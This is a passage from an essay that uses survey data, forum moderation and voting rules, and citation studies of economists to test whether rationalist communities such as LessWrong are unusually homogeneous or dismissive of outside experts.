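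| Community | Year | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JavaScript developers | 2025 | 92.7% |
| Stack Overflow users | 2022 | 92% |
| LessWrong users | 2024 | 91.6% (male at birth) |
| ACX readers | 2025 | 87.8% |
| Wikipedia editors | 2024 | 80% |
| Americans who get news on Reddit | 2025 | 67% |
| Interactive fiction forum | 2025 | 67% |
| Archive of Our Own users | 2022 | 5.4% (cisgender) |
| Tolkien fan fiction readers and writers | 2025 | 5% |

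Small differences in this table mean little, because they can come from how a survey handles missing answers. In the *Nix Community Survey 2024 Results* thread, users of Nix, a software tool, calculated that men had been 76.5% of all respondents in 2022 but 90% of those who answered the gender question. In 2024, when almost nobody skipped it, the figure was 83.7%. Related communities can also differ. State of CSS (2026), a survey about the language used to style web pages, had 86% men, about seven points fewer than the JavaScript survey.

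Survey results also depend on whether a survey counts only regulars or everyone who has ever visited. Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 27% of American men and 23% of American women use Reddit. That would make its users only about 53% men, compared with 67% of those who regularly get news there. LessWrong's respondents are mostly regulars, so Wikipedia's editors are a better comparison than its readers. Respondents to the interactive fiction survey were also mainly committed members, since half had entered a game in one of two competitions.

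Rationalists are at the male end of this range, alongside programmers, but they stand out much less by race. Wiki Education reports that 80.3% of Wikipedia's American editors are white. Among American respondents on Archive of Our Own, the figure was 77.9%. The same share of LessWrong respondents were non-Hispanic white, although LessWrong's respondents came from many countries. The interactive fiction survey had no Black respondents, which troubled some members, though the sample was small.

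Members of all these communities also tend to be highly educated. About 79% of the interactive fiction respondents and 77% of the JavaScript developers had a degree, and 79% of the Tolkien fans had some qualification beyond high school. A community that mostly exchanges long written texts or code will probably attract people who liked university, whether or not it cares about rationality.

Religion is a belief, so it bears more directly on intellectual homogeneity. About 89% of LessWrong respondents were atheists or agnostics. In the interactive fiction survey, 70% had no religion, and among the Tolkien fans, 53% were non-religious and 26% Christian. The questions don't match exactly, since someone can have no religion and still believe in a god, as members of the interactive fiction forum pointed out. Tolkien, who called *The Lord of the Rings* a fundamentally Catholic work, may also attract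 Christians. But the gap is wide enough that rationalists probably are unusually uniform about religion, even compared with other educated forum users. Comparable figures for Wikipedia or Stack Overflow would make this conclusion much firmer.

None of these surveys included questions about what members had read or how they decide whom to believe. They can therefore show whether rationalists are unusually alike in background, but not whether Han is right about shared sources, which is the more serious criticism.

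### Politics in university departments

Registered Democrats far outnumber registered Republicans among professors in several fields, which is a problem for critics who want rationalists to be more like a university. In 2016 Mitchell Langbert, Anthony Quain and Daniel Klein looked up the voter registrations of professors at 40 leading American universities and found 4.5 Democrats for every Republican in economics, 8.6 in law, 17.4 in psychology and 33.5 in history.

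ACX readers in 2025 had 6.5 Democrats for every Republican, which puts them between the economists and the lawyers. The comparison is rough because the data come from years far apart, and the figures for economists and lawyers count voter registrations, while the ACX figure comes from a survey that people in other countries also took. Still, psychology departments are probably more politically one-sided than the blog's readership. Reddit's news readers are much more mixed. Pew Research Center found that 63% were Democrats and 34% were Republicans, counting those who leaned toward each party, a ratio of less than two to one.

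A university's historians and psychologists may vote alike, but they have very different ideas about what counts as good evidence, and students have to satisfy both. This sort of variety is an advantage that party registrations don't show, and Weyl's complaint was about it.

### What happens to a specialist who disagrees

Online communities also differ in how they treat experts. Their attitudes are hard to compare because no survey seems to have asked Wikipedia editors, Hacker News users and rationalists the same questions about specialists. But their rules are public, and those rules affect specialists regardless of members' attitudes.

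Wikipedia requires editors to support disputed statements with reliable published sources, and it bars original research, meaning facts or conclusions that nobody has published elsewhere. It also gives each view space in proportion to its support in those sources. Specialists who represent their field's mainstream view can therefore overrule a crowd of amateurs by citing the literature, but those who disagree with that view will usually lose, even if they are right.

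The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse described losing this way in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* in 2012. He had studied the trial that followed the 1886 Haymarket bombing in Chicago, and he knew from the court records that Wikipedia's article was wrong to say the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bomb. Other editors reversed his corrections and asked for published secondary sources. When he later cited his own book, they told him that one book couldn't outweigh all the others.

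AskHistorians, a history forum on Reddit, relies more on the judgement of its moderators. They delete answers that are thin, speculative or uninformed by current scholarship, however many votes they have. Writers must supply sources when asked. A historian with an unorthodox view has a better chance there than on Wikipedia, because an answer can include the historian's own reasoning, though it must also show that the writer knows what other historians think.

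Hacker News and LessWrong rely mainly on readers' votes. According to Hacker News's FAQ, the site ranks a story by dividing its points by a power of its age, and software and moderators adjust the ranking. If that power were 2, a story posted 24 hours ago would need 36 times as many points as one posted four hours ago to rank equally. So a specialist who spends a day checking the literature before replying may find that most readers have left.

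Voting can also bury a specialist's comment when the specialist's view is unpopular. Suppose 50 readers vote on a comment, and the 20 who agree with it upvote it while the 30 who disagree downvote it. Its score is −10. If six of the 30 upvote it instead because it is well argued, its score is +2. LessWrong encourages such upvotes by having a separate vote for agreement, but its established members have stronger votes, which can cancel the effect. If five of the 24 remaining downvotes counted for three points each, the score would fall to −8. On Hacker News, a user's karma doesn't raise the rank of their posts.

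Votes work better when readers can check an answer for themselves. On Stack Overflow they can run the code, so a programmer everyone doubts can quickly prove them wrong. Readers of a post about Alzheimer's disease can't run a drug trial, so they have to judge the post by how convincing it sounds.

Wikipedia's design protects experts much better than LessWrong's does, as long as the experts agree with their profession. But it also prevents Wikipedia from taking up new ideas before the profession does. Under its rules, Yudkowsky's warnings about AI in the 2000s would have counted as original research or a fringe view. A forum for new ideas can't adopt those rules without giving up its purpose, but it could borrow from AskHistorians, for instance by asking anyone who rejects a field's consensus to first summarize the case for that consensus.

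LessWrong's rules are close to those of Hacker News, so they are not evidence of unusual disdain for outside experts. Wikipedia's editors have to cite professors but may think no better of them than rationalists do. Unlike Hacker News, LessWrong screens newcomers and gives established members extra voting power, both of which make it harder for an outside specialist to be heard.

### Economists as a professional comparison

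Academic economists make a good comparison because many rationalists admire them and because people accuse both groups of the same faults. *The Superiority of Economists* (2015), by the sociologists Fourcade and Ollion and the economist Algan, reports that 81% of the citations in economics journals in 1997 were to other work in economics, compared with 59% within political science, 53% within anthropology and 52% within sociology.

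They also counted citations in the leading American journal in each of three disciplines from 2000 to 2009. The table gives the percentage of each journal's references that went to the top 25 journals in each field.

| Journal | Economics | Political science | Sociology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *American Economic Review* | 40.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| *American Political Science Review* | 4.1 | 17.5 | 1.0 |
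| *American Sociological Review* | 2.3 | 2.0 | 22 |

The *American Economic Review* had almost 30,000 references in that decade, so 0.3% is about 90 citations of leading sociology journals, or one for every ten papers. The sociologists cited leading economics journals about 14 times for every ten papers. Part of the difference is because these counts leave out books, which matter more in sociology and political science.

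In a 2006 survey, 57.3% of economists disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline, compared with 9.4% of psychologists and 31.7% of historians. Researchers approached 100 professors in each field and 44% of the economists replied, so the economists' figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points. An error of that size would not explain the gap between economists and psychologists.

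Fourcade and colleagues quote the economist Richard Freeman, who wrote that sociologists and political scientists "know less than we do, or so we believe". They also quote an eminent professor who said that once colleagues call your argument anecdotal, "that's the end of you". Weyl accused rationalists of a similar attitude, writing that they dismiss input not formulated in their terms. *Citation Patterns in Economics and Beyond* attributes the economists' attitude partly to the way their discipline models itself on the natural sciences. Rationalists model good thinking on probability theory, and may have picked up a similar attitude that way.

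The figures on economists are old, and the profession seems to have opened up since. In 2020 Joshua Angrist and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Economic Literature* that economists were citing other social sciences more often, and that other disciplines were also citing economics more.

Economists also resemble rationalists in how they take criticism. The American Economic Association's own *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published the attack by Fourcade's team. The World Economic Forum's *Are economists superior?* (2014) describes the wide attention it drew in economics departments and on blogs. The Nobel-winning economist Paul Krugman took its basic point to be that successful economists tend to be intellectually arrogant. These responses show that the profession was willing to listen to its critics, as Alexander was when he published Weyl's answer, but not how much it changed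 as a result.

No one has published a figure for rationalists comparable to economists' 81% self-citation rate. A researcher could get one by counting how many of the links in LessWrong posts lead to LessWrong and related blogs, but would have to adjust for the community's size. Suppose economists write 30% of the social science relevant to their papers. At a self-citation rate of 81%, their odds of citing their own field are about ten times what they would be if they ignored discipline. If rationalists write only 1% of what is relevant to their posts, a rate of just 50% would make their odds of linking to their own community about 99 times what they would be if they ignored who wrote the work. A small community can therefore have a lower self-citation rate than economics and still favor its own work much more strongly.

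The little evidence on attitudes to other fields favours people close to the rationalists. More than 55% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey wanted their field to become more multidisciplinary, while only 42.1% of the economists thought interdisciplinary knowledge was generally better. The questions differ, but the economists' answers make it hard to call rationalists uniquely contemptuous of other fields.

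### Should rationalists meet a higher standard?

A critic can object that being no worse than economists is a poor defence, because economists claim expertise only in economics, while the Sequences are supposed to make people think better about everything. On this view, a community that has studied bias for nearly twenty years and is still as insular as an economics department has failed by its own standard.

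If rationalists claim to judge outside experts more fairly than other educated people do, evidence that they are about average would count against that claim. It would not show that they are unusually closed-minded, which is what critics usually allege.

How much rationalists have promised also varies a lot. Caplan's claim that the community's method gives the one objective view sets a very high standard. Muehlhauser said only that LessWrong's users were generally more rational than most people, which could be true even if they were no better than economists. The name LessWrong implies only that people can improve. Testing that would require comparing members with similar people who hadn't had the training. The Center for Applied Rationality could admit workshop applicants by lottery and check a year later whether those who attended responded better to a specialist's corrections than those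 who didn't.

Holding people who try to reason well to a higher standard also penalizes them for saying what they are trying to do, while someone who has never thought about bias escapes criticism. If claiming to reason better than others justifies a higher standard, economists should be held to one too, given what Freeman said they believe about sociologists.

Influence is a better reason to expect more of some rationalists, much as Cremer expected more of effective altruism because of its ambitions. If members of the interactive fiction forum share a mistake about puzzles, nobody outside it suffers. An organisation that advises governments on AI, or asks donors for money on the grounds that its staff reason unusually well, owes outsiders much better evidence, as Karnofsky told the Singularity Institute in 2012. People who just read Astral Codex Ten don't owe outsiders that evidence, because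 they don't have that influence or make that claim about their reasoning.
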